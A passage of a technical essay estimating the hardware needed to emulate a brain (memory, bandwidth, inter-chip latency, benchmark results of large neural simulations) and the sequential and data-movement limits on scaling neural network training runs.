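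Longer time steps give results in between. The roadmap's appendix lists a 2007 estimate by the neuroscientist John Fiala, who assumed 10^14 synapses, each updated every 10 milliseconds. His result was 256,000 TB/s, or about 76,000 H100s. But the inputs listed for his estimate, which include 16 bytes per synapse, multiply to 160,000 TB/s, which would take 48,000 H100s.

The figure of 2,400 chips is optimistic. Chips fetch memory in blocks of 32 bytes or more, so if the synapses that a spike reaches are scattered, three quarters of each block is wasted and the count rises to nearly 10,000. Memory latency also adds delay, because the program must identify which neuron fired before it can look up the synapses. *Computational characteristics and hardware implications of brain tissue simulations* (2019) reports that event-driven execution and memory latency most affected current-based models, in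 which each spike adds a current to the receiving neuron. Other models spent most of their time on the memory traffic of clock-driven updates.

Storage is hard to avoid, but it can be reduced. Sandberg and Bostrom cite theoretical estimates that a synapse holds between a quarter of a bit and five bits of information, while their table allows 32 bits of state. With one byte of state instead of four, the network would need 5,000 TB and fit on 62,500 H100s. Most of that would be addresses, so further savings would have to come from describing the wiring more compactly. Izhikevich regenerated the connections at every step, but this works only for wiring that follows a formula, which a particular person's wiring doesn't.

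Chips that keep all their data on the processor have enough bandwidth but too little memory. The Groq 3 could easily read its 500 MB every millisecond, but storing 8,000 TB would take 16 million of these chips.

The electrophysiological model balances arithmetic and memory reads better, but it needs far more hardware. At 10^22 FLOP/s, the arithmetic takes 10 million H100s. Reading 10,000 TB at each of 10,000 steps per second takes 30 million, while storing the data takes only 125,000. The model does 100 operations per byte read, rather than one for every 8 bytes, so an estimate based on operations alone is too low by only a factor of three. If the corrected figure of 10^21 FLOP/s is right, the factor is 30.

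### Sending spikes from chip to chip

These counts exclude traffic between chips. If 28,000 Rubins share the network, each holds about 3.6 million neurons. Each neuron has 10,000 targets, and if the program placed neurons at random, an average neuron's targets would be spread across about 8,400 chips.

To limit traffic, each chip sends only the identity of each neuron that fires, once to each chip that needs it. This is enough because the receiving chip already stores the synapses. Three bytes can identify one of 3.6 million neurons when the sending chip and the millisecond are already known. Each chip then sends 3.6 million spikes per second to 8,400 destinations, or about 0.09 TB/s, nearly half the capacity of its 0.2 TB/s network link. With eight bytes per spike, the traffic would be 0.24 TB/s, more than the link could carry in real time.

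Even with three bytes, the number of messages is a problem. In any millisecond, each chip has spikes for almost every other chip. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a simulation that combined all the spikes from one node to another into a single message. This helps, but each Rubin would still have to send 28,000 messages per millisecond, or one every 36 nanoseconds.

The program can do better in two ways. One is to pool spikes by rack. Each rack can receive one copy of a spike over the network, and its 72 chips can share that copy over NVLink, so each spike crosses the network at most 385 times. With four-byte labels, network traffic falls to about 0.006 TB/s per chip. Traffic inside the rack is heavier, at about 0.12 TB/s into each chip, but it uses links that carry 1.8 TB/s.

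The other is to put connected neurons on the same chip. Most of the brain's connections are short, and the roadmap describes deciding what to put on each node as the main problem in parallel simulation. If nine out of ten connections stayed within a chip, each spike would need to reach about 980 other chips instead of 8,400, and direct traffic would fall to 0.011 TB/s.

These averages assume that all neurons fire about equally often and at unrelated times. If a tenth of them fired within the same millisecond, the chips would have to send a hundred times the usual number of spikes, and the simulation would pause until they had all arrived.

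### A limit on speed that more chips can't raise

A spike takes time to travel along an axon and cross a synapse. If the shortest delay between any two neurons on different chips is one millisecond, a spike that leaves one chip can't affect another until at least a millisecond of brain time later. Each chip can therefore simulate a full millisecond before it has to stop and collect spikes from the others, any of which might change what happens next.

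One second of brain time thus needs at least 1,000 exchanges, one after another. If an exchange takes 10 microseconds, the exchanges alone take 10 milliseconds, and the simulation can't run more than 100 times faster than life:

maximum speed = shortest delay between chips / time per exchange

This is Amdahl's law with a fixed serial part. A machine that needs one millisecond to compute one millisecond of brain time, plus 10 microseconds for the exchange, runs at 0.99 times real time. With ten times as many chips it runs at 9.1 times real time, and with a hundred times as many it runs at 50 times, but it never reaches 100 times however many chips are added. These figures assume that the exchange takes no longer on a larger machine, which is optimistic because each chip has more chips to exchange data with.

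A shorter delay lowers the limit in proportion. If some connections between chips take only 0.1 milliseconds, the limit is ten times real time. Gap junctions, which link neurons electrically without a spike, have almost no delay, so the chips would have to exchange voltages at every step. The roadmap describes gap junctions as relatively rare in mammals, and placing both neurons on the same chip where possible would reduce this communication.

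Placing neighboring neurons on the same chip helps here too, because the connections that leave a chip are then longer and slower on average. Some connections between chips would still have short delays, because some neurons sit at the boundary wherever the program divides the tissue. Chips that hold adjacent tissue would therefore have to exchange spikes often, but chips that hold distant tissue could do so less often.

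The other limits can be even lower. The table shows how fast 28,000 Rubins could run the spiking network under each limit alone, assuming the program reads each synapse when a spike reaches it.

| Limit | Fastest speed, relative to real time |
|---|---|
| General arithmetic | 330× |
| Memory bandwidth for synapses | 76× |
| Links, neurons placed at random, spikes sent directly | 2× |
| Links, neurons placed at random, spikes pooled by rack | 15× |
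| Links, nine in ten connections within a chip | 19× |
| One 10-microsecond exchange per millisecond of brain time | 100× |

The links between chips, which the roadmap's tables omit, limit the speed in every arrangement. Real-time simulation looks possible with any of the three, at least if the firing rate is as low as assumed. At a firing rate of 10 Hz, the memory and link figures would all be a tenth as large, and random placement with direct messages would run at only a fifth of real-time speed.

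Sandberg and Bostrom observed in 2008 that small simulations run faster, up to a limit set by communication between processors, and expected even early brain emulations to run close to real time. The budget is compatible with that, but it offers much less support for the idea that a simulated person could think thousands of times faster on conventional chips. With a simulated delay of one millisecond, running at 1,000 times real time would require all the chips to exchange spikes within a microsecond, and light in a fiber takes half a microsecond to cross a 100-meter hall.

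### The 2025 estimates

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give more recent figures for mammals in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of their report on the field. The lower three rows of the table use these figures with the H100-class chip.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Processing | 5–10×10^15 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Memory | 1–2 TB | 1,000–3,000 TB |
| Chips for processing | 5–10 | 10,000 |
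| Chips for memory capacity | 13–25 | 13,000–38,000 |
| Chips to read all state every 0.1 ms | 3,000–6,000 | 3–9 million |

According to the full report, a simulation of the brain of a fruit fly or of *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, would fit comfortably on a single modern graphics processor.

The report works through two models. The simpler one has point neurons and synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The other has five compartments per neuron, Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Neither includes long-term changes in the synapses, so a person simulated this way couldn't form new memories. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that highly detailed models might need hundreds of compartments per neuron.

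Schons, one of the report's lead authors, estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that simulating a mouse brain made of the simplest possible neurons would take about 20 GPUs, and a human brain 20,000. With 80 gigabytes each, those GPUs would hold 1.6 TB and 1,600 TB, which suggests that the counts reflect memory capacity. They aren't enough for real time if the program updates everything at every time step. Each GPU would need 24 milliseconds to read its memory for every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, so the simulation would run 240 times slower than real time. Schons also expects a slowdown, because the GPUs would spend most of their time moving data. He describes a human-scale simulation on 14,000 GPUs that ran at 1/120 of real time.

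The mouse figure may be low. Thomas Nowotny, quoted in a University of Sussex news article, puts the number of connections in a mouse brain at around 10^12 and the data at several terabytes. The web summary's values, about 500 million synapses per cubic millimeter and a volume of 420 to 460 cubic millimeters, give only about 2.2×10^11 synapses. At 8 bytes per synapse, using Nowotny's count would raise the memory needed from 1.8 TB to 8 TB and the number of chips from about 20 to 100.

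The 2025 memory figure for the human brain is also well below the roadmap's 8,000 TB, partly because it covers only the state variables that change during a run. It leaves out the addresses of the connections, which would add 4,000 TB at the roadmap's four bytes for each of 10^15 connections.

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the bandwidth between chips are now the main bottlenecks in simulating mammalian brains, ahead of processing power. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom thought processing speed was a more serious problem than storing the model. Much of the change is due to processing power growing much faster than memory. The El Capitan supercomputer, at 1.74×10^18 FLOP/s, already exceeds the roadmap's processing requirement for a spiking network, but its 5,400 TB of memory would hold only two thirds of the network's state.

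Their own estimates support the point about capacity, though not by a wide margin, since memory requires between one and five times as many chips as processing does. The point about links rests on other evidence, because their estimates assume that links between chips don't become the bottleneck. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold, and as evidence against it they cite earlier studies of brain simulators, including one from 2014 that identified bandwidth between machines as a key bottleneck. *Computational characteristics and hardware implications of brain tissue simulations* instead attributes the loss of performance in distributed simulations to network latency, which more bandwidth wouldn't reduce.

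Updating synapses only when spikes arrive would reduce both the processing and the bandwidth needed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it would cut processing by a factor of roughly 100 or more, even if the program still updated detailed neurons at every time step. The roadmap found spike-driven and time-based updating about equally fast, but the two sources disagree mostly because they define time-based updating differently. In the 2025 estimates, a time-based program updates every synapse at every step, while in the formula from Brette and colleagues it updates only the neurons. Neither method reduces the memory needed to hold the synapses, so 20,000 chips would still be close to the minimum for Schons's simplest model of a human brain, however rarely its neurons fired.

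## What large brain simulations have measured

Izhikevich's 2005 simulation had about 10^11 neurons and almost 10^15 synapses, and it regenerated its connections because it couldn't store them. It took 50 days on a cluster of 27 processors to simulate one second of brain activity. Its real-time factor, the number of seconds it ran per simulated second, was therefore 4.3 million. Even if the work had divided perfectly, running in real time would have required about 117 million such processors.

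In 2006, Djurfeldt and colleagues measured how well large brain simulations divide across processors. Their largest network had 22 million neurons and 11 billion synapses. Performance rose in proportion to the number of processors up to 4,096, but at 8,192 the overhead reached 23%, so doubling the number of processors gave roughly 1.6 times the performance.

### Where the time goes in different neuron models

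*Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models* (Cremonesi and Schürmann, 2020) predicts running times from the number of operations, bytes and messages a simulation needs. It compares three published models. In the Brunel model, neurons are points, and each spike adds a fixed current to the receiving neuron. In the Reconstructed model, every neuron has a detailed branching shape, and synapses open channels in the membrane, so the effect of a spike depends on the receiving neuron's voltage at the time. The Simplified model has the same synapses as the Reconstructed model, but each neuron is a point.

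| | Brunel | Simplified | Reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per neuron per simulated second | 230,000 | 17 million | 8.5 billion |
| Data moved | 1 MB | 130 MB | 31 GB |
| FLOP per byte | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Neurons one processor can run in real time | 16,000 | 790 | 1.7 |

The first two rows assume that synaptic events arrive at a rate of 1 Hz. The last row assumes an 18-core Intel processor limited only by memory bandwidth. The most detailed model needs about 37,000 times as many operations as the simplest, yet all three have very low arithmetic intensity. Rubin's general arithmetic units need about 6 FLOP per byte for full use, so any of these models would leave at least 95% of that capacity unused.

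Cremonesi and Schürmann predicted that if the program fetched everything from main memory at every time step, all three models would use up the Intel processor's memory bandwidth before all its cores were busy. The Simplified and Reconstructed models reach that point first because they have to update the state of each synapse at every step. The detailed shape of the neurons makes little difference.

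Memory latency matters most for the Brunel model, which spends most of its time delivering spikes. Delivering each spike means accessing memory addresses that the processor couldn't have predicted. Since the spikes don't depend on one another, a core can request data for several at once, and its speed depends on how many requests it can have under way. More cores can make more requests, until they use up the available memory bandwidth.

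A program can save bandwidth by taking one neuron through several time steps while its data is in the cache, before moving on to the next neuron. It has to stop when spikes from other neurons could arrive, so the saving depends on how many time steps fit into the shortest delay between neurons. In the Simplified model only one time step fits, so the method saves no bandwidth.

In their predictions for clusters, network latency always became the main limit once the cluster was large enough, and adding machines could then slow the simulation down. Network bandwidth was never the main limit. Simple neurons also lost much of their speed advantage on large clusters. A large Brunel network ran about 10,000 times faster than a Reconstructed one on ten machines, but only about 100 times faster on large clusters, because waiting for messages takes a similar time however complex the neurons are.

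How quickly latency comes to dominate depends on how the machines exchange spikes. Cremonesi and Schürmann assumed that the machines pass messages around a ring, so total latency grows in proportion to the number of machines. With 1,000 machines, this takes 999 rounds, whereas a method in which machines exchange data in pairs can finish in ten. They also tested their processor predictions on unconnected neurons given random input, which is very different from a working brain model.

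### A square millimeter of cortex as a speed test

The best evidence on strong scaling comes from a model that Potjans and Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the tissue under one square millimeter of cortical surface, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. Researchers have run this microcircuit on many kinds of hardware, normally in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The shortest delay between neurons is also 0.1 milliseconds, so the processors must exchange spikes at every step, or 10,000 times per simulated second. The wiring is random, so no arrangement of neurons across processors keeps most of the traffic local.

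Simulating the microcircuit takes very little arithmetic. Its neurons fire about 3.2 times per second, so each simulated second involves nearly a billion synaptic events, plus 770 million neuron updates. At 10 FLOP for each event or update, the total is about 1.7×10^10 FLOP per simulated second. A V100 rated at 10^14 FLOP/s should run the model nearly 6,000 times faster than real time, but in 2018 it took 1.8 seconds to simulate one second. The rating applies to matrix multiplication, but even an estimate based on a tenth of it would overstate the speed by a factor of about a thousand.

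*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collects the published results up to 2023. The figures for 2026 come from *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026).

| Year | Hardware | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 |
| 2018 | CPU cluster, 3 machines | 4.6 |
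| 2018 | CPU cluster, 12 machines | 2.5 |
| 2018 | One V100 GPU | 1.8 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1.0 |
| 2022 | One newer CPU machine | 0.67 |
| 2022 | Two newer CPU machines | 0.53 |
| 2022 | IBM system, 345 FPGAs | 0.25 |
| 2023 | One RTX 4090 GPU | 0.27 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 0.05 |
| 2026 | 4 Graphcore IPUs | 0.044 |
| 2026 | 8 Graphcore IPUs | 0.064 |

SpiNNaker is a neuromorphic machine made of many small, low-power processors. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular job. Graphcore's IPU is an AI chip with 1,472 cores, each with its own memory.

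On the CPU clusters, adding machines soon brought little further speedup. In 2018, going from three machines to twelve made the simulation only 1.9 times faster. If Amdahl's law holds, these two results imply that extra machines couldn't shorten about 1.8 seconds of the run time per simulated second, so no number of machines could have reached real time. The simulation ran fastest on twelve machines, although the cluster had 32. On newer hardware in 2022, adding a second machine made the simulation only a quarter faster.

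Doubling the number of IPUs from four to eight slowed the simulation, increasing the time per step from 4.4 to 6.4 microseconds. Four chips run 35,328 threads, or separate streams of instructions, which share about 96,000 synaptic events per step, an average of 2.7 each. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that the busiest thread gets between 5 and 14 times the average, depending on how the program divides the network. The other threads have to wait for it to finish. Using eight chips halves the average but requires coordination among twice as many cores.

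Fixed delays matter more as the simulation gets faster. Neuroscientists would like to run the microcircuit at 100 times real time to study learning over hours or days. Each step would then have to finish in one microsecond. Senk and colleagues point out that a message takes about 5 microseconds on an older InfiniBand network and 0.5 on a modern one. GPUs add another delay because the main processor has to launch each piece of work. One leading simulator launches four pieces of work per step, and each launch takes at least 2.5 microseconds on an older NVIDIA system. These launches alone limit it to ten times real time on that system.

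The fastest systems gained their speed mainly by shortening these waits. In neuroAIx, circuits fetch synapse data directly from memory, without going through a processor core, and links between distant boards reduce the number of hops a spike needs. It ran five times faster than the IBM system and used a tenth as many FPGAs. The four IPUs hold the whole network in 3.8 gigabytes of on-chip memory, where a core can read any address in six clock cycles. Four is the smallest number of chips that can hold this network, and also the number that runs it fastest.

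Much of SpiNNaker's improvement came from software. The designers intended the machine for steps of one millisecond, and the first attempt at 0.1 milliseconds had to run 20 times slower than the brain. A year later, another team used twice as many boards with the same type of chip and let several cores share the processing of spikes. They also chose new starting voltages, because the old ones made too many neurons fire in the first step. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) distinguishes finishing every step on time from keeping up with real time on average. A brain model that controls a robot may need to finish every step on time, and a burst of spikes can then make it miss a deadline even if it is fast enough on average.

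One machine, BrainScaleS, does not use time steps. It gives each neuron its own analog circuit, whose voltage changes continuously as a real neuron's does, but 10,000 times faster. A wafer has only 43 million synapses, so the researchers had to run a reduced version of the microcircuit, and Senk and colleagues leave BrainScaleS out of their main comparison.

The benchmark's accuracy test is also fairly easy to pass. It compares statistics such as firing rates and correlations between neurons, which stay the same if a program replaces all the synaptic weights in a group with their average. A simulator can therefore pass without storing individual weights, and the IBM system generates its synapses as needed. This saves a lot of memory traffic, but a simulation of learning has to store each weight because the weights change.

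### Larger networks

*Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) argues that larger networks are easier to simulate for their size than the microcircuit because they are less densely connected, though results so far don't suggest that they are easy. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025), Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues simulated patches of 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses. With one area on each of 32 V100 GPUs, the simulation had a real-time factor of about 15, meaning that each simulated second took about 15 seconds to compute.

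Each of those GPUs held two and a half times as many synapses as the microcircuit. The microcircuit's factor was 1.8 on a single V100, so we would expect a factor of 4 or 5 here if the GPUs didn't have to communicate. The two runs used different software, and the macaque model's activity fluctuates, so communication may not explain the whole difference. But Golosio and colleagues call spike communication the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons on clusters.

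Human models on this scale are slower still. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) cites a model of one hemisphere, with millions of neurons and billions of synapses, that takes about 200 core-hours to simulate ten seconds on 768 cores, which is about 94 times slower than real time.

Three recent simulations are much larger, either in neurons or in hardware. The Allen Institute announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, covering 86 connected regions, on the Fugaku supercomputer (Dueweke, 2025). Researchers at Fudan University built the Digital Brain, which has as many neurons as a human brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated the same number of neurons with twice as many synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen.

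| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 | 145,728 Fugaku nodes |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | 14,012 GPUs |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,200 | 18,432 LineShine nodes |

Of the two human-scale networks, the Digital Brain has about a twentieth of the 10^15 connections in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, and CerebroSim has a tenth. The Digital Brain appears to be the simulation that Schons said ran at 1/120 of real time, or a real-time factor of 120. According to Golosio and colleagues, the Digital Brain doesn't store information about individual synapses. If it had 10^15 connections and stored each one separately, it would need much more memory and would probably run more slowly.

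The mouse simulation uses more detailed, biophysical neurons but covers only the cortex. Feng and colleagues estimate that it sustained 7.3×10^15 FLOP/s, less than 2% of the roughly 4×10^17 FLOP/s that Fugaku can reach. CerebroSim sustained 2.4×10^16 FLOP/s, or 1.1% of its nodes' combined peak of 2.2×10^18 FLOP/s. Estimating either simulation's speed from the machine's peak FLOP/s alone would have given a figure at least 50 times too high.

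CerebroSim's spike messages average only 357 bytes, while the network links work well only with packets of several kilobytes. Feng and colleagues calculate that such small messages would use about 4% of a link's bandwidth, so their program combines messages going the same way. In the simulated brain, a spike takes 76 time steps on average to reach its targets, so the program can also send it while the processors are still computing. Compared with the standard method, in which every process receives all the spikes and discards those it doesn't need, this raised performance by 59% to 262%.

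The simulation kept 91% of its efficiency when the network grew in proportion to the machine, from 144 nodes to 18,432. This is the situation Gustafson described. With the network size fixed, the whole-brain network ran about 3.8 times faster on 18,432 nodes than on 4,608, the fewest with enough memory to hold it. Half a brain ran only about 1.5 times faster on 18,432 nodes than on 9,216, because the processors finished computing before the messages had arrived. Djurfeldt and colleagues had gained about as much from their last doubling of machine size twenty years earlier.

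To reach this size, CerebroSim uses point neurons and synapses that never change. It also simplifies the wiring: brain scans determine how strongly about 20,000 small blocks of tissue connect to one another, but the individual connections are random. The program can therefore regenerate a synapse from a stored random seed when a spike has to cross it, much as Izhikevich's did. In a test on less than 1% of the brain, regenerating synapses and using a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of its previous level.

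Golosio and colleagues ran a network of 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs, storing each synapse individually. They estimate from the network's memory use that JUPITER, a newer supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, could hold 20 billion neurons, about as many as in the human cortex, and 10^14 synapses. This is only an extrapolation, although Futurism reported that the team had demonstrated a network of this size running on JUPITER. To estimate memory use and construction time beyond 1,024 GPUs, the researchers had four GPUs build their share of a larger network. They did not run it, so this method does not estimate the simulation's speed.

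Simulations of a fruit fly's brain can use its real wiring, because electron microscopy has mapped its over 10^5 neurons and 5×10^7 synapses, fewer synapses than the microcircuit has. Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted this network onto 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 neuromorphic chips and reported that it ran orders of magnitude faster than on conventional hardware, with a bigger advantage when fewer neurons fired. The main difficulty was the irregular wiring, since each chip can store only a limited number of connections into and out of its neurons. The model again treats neurons as simple points, and Schöfmann and colleagues note that Loihi's design restricts the precision of weights, the delays and the types of neuron it can simulate.

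## Training a model: how many updates must come one after another

A brain simulation has to finish each time step before it starts the next, and training a neural network has the same constraint. In each update, the training program runs the network on a batch of examples and calculates the loss, a number that is high when the network's predictions are bad. It then works backward through the layers to find the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, and changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The next update can't start until this one ends, because its gradient depends on the new weights.

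Within an update, the examples don't depend on one another. A thousand chips can each process a thousandth of the batch and then average their gradients. The updates themselves still come one at a time:

shortest training time = number of updates × shortest time per update

The time per update depends on how long the chips take to exchange results and on the number of layers, because the layers must be computed one after another, first forward and then backward. A network with 100 layers of two matrix multiplications each needs a chain of 400 matrix multiplications per update. Over 100,000 updates, the chain is 40 million multiplications long.

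Training runs rarely last more than six months because the hardware and software may be obsolete by the end, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. Most of the growth in training compute has come from adding chips. Researchers trained the original transformer on 8 GPUs for 12 hours in 2017, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 GPUs for two months.

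### How large a batch is worth using

Larger batches can reduce the number of updates needed to train a model. The gradient from a small batch is mostly noise, so one update on a batch of 200 examples makes about as much progress as two updates on batches of 100. Once a batch is large enough, any two random batches give nearly the same gradient, and doubling the batch size barely reduces the number of updates.

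McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. They define a noise scale, which is roughly the batch size at which the noise in the gradient is as large as the gradient itself. The progress from one update is then

progress = greatest possible progress / (1 + noise scale/batch size)

A batch equal to the noise scale makes half the greatest possible progress. Averaged over a whole training run, this gives

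(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1

S is the number of updates needed to reach a chosen loss, and E is the number of examples processed in those updates. Smin is the smallest possible S, which requires very large batches, and Emin is the smallest possible E, which requires very small ones. The critical batch size is Emin/Smin.

Suppose a language model needs at least 50,000 updates and at least 200 billion tokens to reach its target, though no single run can achieve both minimums. Its critical batch size is the minimum tokens divided by the minimum updates, or 4 million tokens.

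| Batch size (tokens) | Updates | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 550,000 | 220 billion |
| 1 million | 250,000 | 250 billion |
| 4 million | 100,000 | 400 billion |
| 16 million | 62,500 | 1 trillion |
| 40 million | 55,000 | 2.2 trillion |

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of tokens. Raising the batch size from there to 40 million tokens takes 5.5 times as much computation. If ten times as many chips are used to keep the time per update the same, the run finishes only 1.8 times sooner. Training needs at least 50,000 updates at any batch size.

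McCandlish and colleagues concede that the derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions", but they tested it on eight tasks and found the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude. The size of that batch ranged from tens of thousands of images for the ImageNet picture collection to millions of time steps for a program learning to play the video game Dota 2.

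### How the critical batch size grows

The noise scale rises during training. As the loss falls, the remaining errors are harder to detect, so it takes more examples to estimate which way to move the weights. McCandlish and colleagues found that larger models have larger noise scales mainly because they reach a lower loss.

Later work on language models points to the amount of training data. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the critical batch size hardly changed with model size when the number of training tokens stayed the same. For a model with 302 million parameters, *Power Lines* (2025) gives their result as

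critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47

where D is the number of training tokens. Epoch AI quotes the same exponent with 17.75 in front, which lowers every value by about a fifth and leaves the rate of growth unchanged. *Power Lines* also found a power law in D in its own experiments, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise reports that the growth comes mostly from the token budget.

| Training tokens | Critical batch size | Updates at that size |
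|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1.1 million | 8,700 |
| 1 trillion | 10 million | 100,000 |
| 100 trillion | 87 million | 1.1 million |

With 100 times as much data, the batch can grow 8.7-fold, but the number of updates still rises 11.5-fold. The bottom row extrapolates a very long way from a small model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used the rule to choose batch sizes for runs of 1 billion to 152 billion tokens, with a safety margin of at least 20%.

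The threshold also depends on how researchers define and measure it. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a model on 10.4 billion tokens and tuned the learning rate (the size of each weight change) separately for each batch size. The best loss varied by at most 0.004 across batch sizes from 256,000 to 2 million tokens, and the paper concludes that all these sizes were below the critical size. Zhang's rule puts the critical size at about 1.2 million tokens for that much data. The two results may be compatible, since the paper looks for a noticeable rise in loss, while Zhang's rule comes from a fit to the number of updates. But careful tuning may also allow larger batches than the rule suggests.

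In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly at several points during training and found the same trend in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They then started a run with small batches and enlarged them as the critical size grew. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed 43% fewer updates than the original run and reached a slightly better loss.

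The critical batch size may differ from the one that gives the best final model, which *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) calls the optimal batch size. In the relation from McCandlish and colleagues, smaller batches always use data more efficiently, so the optimal batch would be a single example. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* proposes a law with an extra term that allows a larger optimum.

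### Dividing one update among many chips

Developers divide the work of an update in four main ways, and usually combine several. One of these, expert parallelism, applies only to mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks one or a few of them for each token.

| Method | What each chip handles | What chips send | How often |
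|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A share of the batch | Gradients for the weights | Once per update |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each weight matrix | Partial results for each token | After every one or two matrix multiplications |
| Pipeline parallelism | A group of layers | A layer's output for each token | At each boundary between groups, forward and back |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | A layer's output for each token | At each layer |

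Falcon-180B, a language model with 180 billion parameters, was trained on 4,096 GPUs. They held 64 copies of the model, each spread over 64 GPUs by dividing the layers into eight groups and each matrix into eight slices. In data parallelism, each copy must receive about two numbers per weight at every update. At two bytes per number, that is 11 gigabytes per GPU, which would take about 0.2 seconds over an H100's network link.

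Tensor parallelism sends far more data than pipeline parallelism. If 12,288 numbers represent each token, eight chips that share a layer exchange about 344,000 numbers per token for each layer, counting both directions. Passing a token across a pipeline boundary and back takes only 24,576. If each group has ten layers, tensor parallelism within the group therefore sends 140 times as much data as crosses the boundary. For this reason, engineers normally keep tensor parallelism within a set of chips connected by NVLink.

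Pipeline parallelism has a different cost. If the whole batch went through eight groups of layers together, only one group would work at a time and the chips would be idle seven eighths of the time. Trainers split the batch into smaller microbatches that follow one another through the pipeline. With a simple schedule, P groups and m microbatches, the idle share is

(P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

which is 18% for eight groups and 32 microbatches. A newer schedule can remove the idle time altogether. On the way back, only the gradients with respect to each layer's inputs have to pass from layer to layer, so the chips can calculate the gradients for the weights whenever they would otherwise be waiting. This takes at least 2P − 1 microbatches, or 15 for eight groups.

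Combining methods of splitting the work reduces the total traffic, because the number of chips is the product of the numbers used by each method, while the traffic is only the sum. But smaller pieces use each chip less efficiently. By the roofline rule, memory bandwidth limits an H100 multiplying square matrices of one-byte numbers until the matrices have about 900 rows.

### The size at which utilization falls

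In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) built a simulator to find the largest training run that chips could finish in three months without spending too much time on data movement. For each run, the simulator tries every way of dividing the work and picks the fastest.

The analysis assumes that developers follow the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, so training compute grows with the square of the model's size. In the baseline, the critical batch size starts at about 4 million tokens for a run the size of GPT-3's and grows with the sixth root of compute. The number of layers grows with roughly the 0.27th power of the parameter count. The analysis leaves out attention, the part of a transformer that combines information across tokens, and assumes that chips never fail. Both simplifications make the results optimistic.

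If efficient scaling ends when utilization drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain, models without experts reach that limit at 3×10^27 FLOP on V100s, 3×10^28 on A100s and 2×10^28 on H100s. The H100's limit is lower than the older A100's because arithmetic speed increased more than memory and network bandwidth between the two.

Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run at the time used 5×10^25 FLOP and that training compute was growing by a factor of four to five each year. It put the 2×10^28 FLOP threshold about three years away, but a 400-fold increase at that rate would take closer to four years, so training runs would reach the threshold in 2028.

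Past the threshold, developers can still train larger models by buying more chips and accepting that each does less work. Newer chips don't remove the network bottleneck by themselves, because a Rubin, like an H100, can do about 20,000 FLOP in the time one byte arrives over its network link. However, NVLink connects 72 Rubins, compared with eight H100s in the baseline.

### The size at which latency forbids the run

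Latency limits training speed no matter how many chips are used. If the chips exchange results after every matrix multiplication, each step in the chain takes at least as long as one small multiplication plus one exchange. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of 4.5 microseconds for a multiplication on an A100 and allow about the same for the network, for a total of 9 microseconds.

In Epoch AI's worked example, a network with 120 layers needs 480 multiplications in sequence for each update, so an update takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. About 1.8 billion such updates fit in three months. At 4 million tokens each, they cover roughly 7×10^15 tokens, enough for a model of nearly 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2×10^31 FLOP. A larger run couldn't finish in three months, however many chips it used.

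In this calculation, the largest possible run is proportional to

(batch size × training time / (layers × latency))²

Doubling the batch size or halving the number of layers therefore quadruples the limit. Any error in the inputs is also squared, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their estimate accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. Keeping the chips busy as well requires many microbatches in the pipeline, which makes each update take at least three times as long and reduces the largest run to a ninth of the size.

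Latency was negligible in the training runs of 2024, when one multiplication on one GPU typically took 1 to 10 milliseconds. It matters only when developers divide the work so finely that each piece takes microseconds.

### What would move the limits

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph repeated the simulation with hypothetical hardware. The table gives the size at which utilization falls for H100s and models without experts.

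| Change | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2×10^28 |
| All latencies ten times lower | 1×10^29 |
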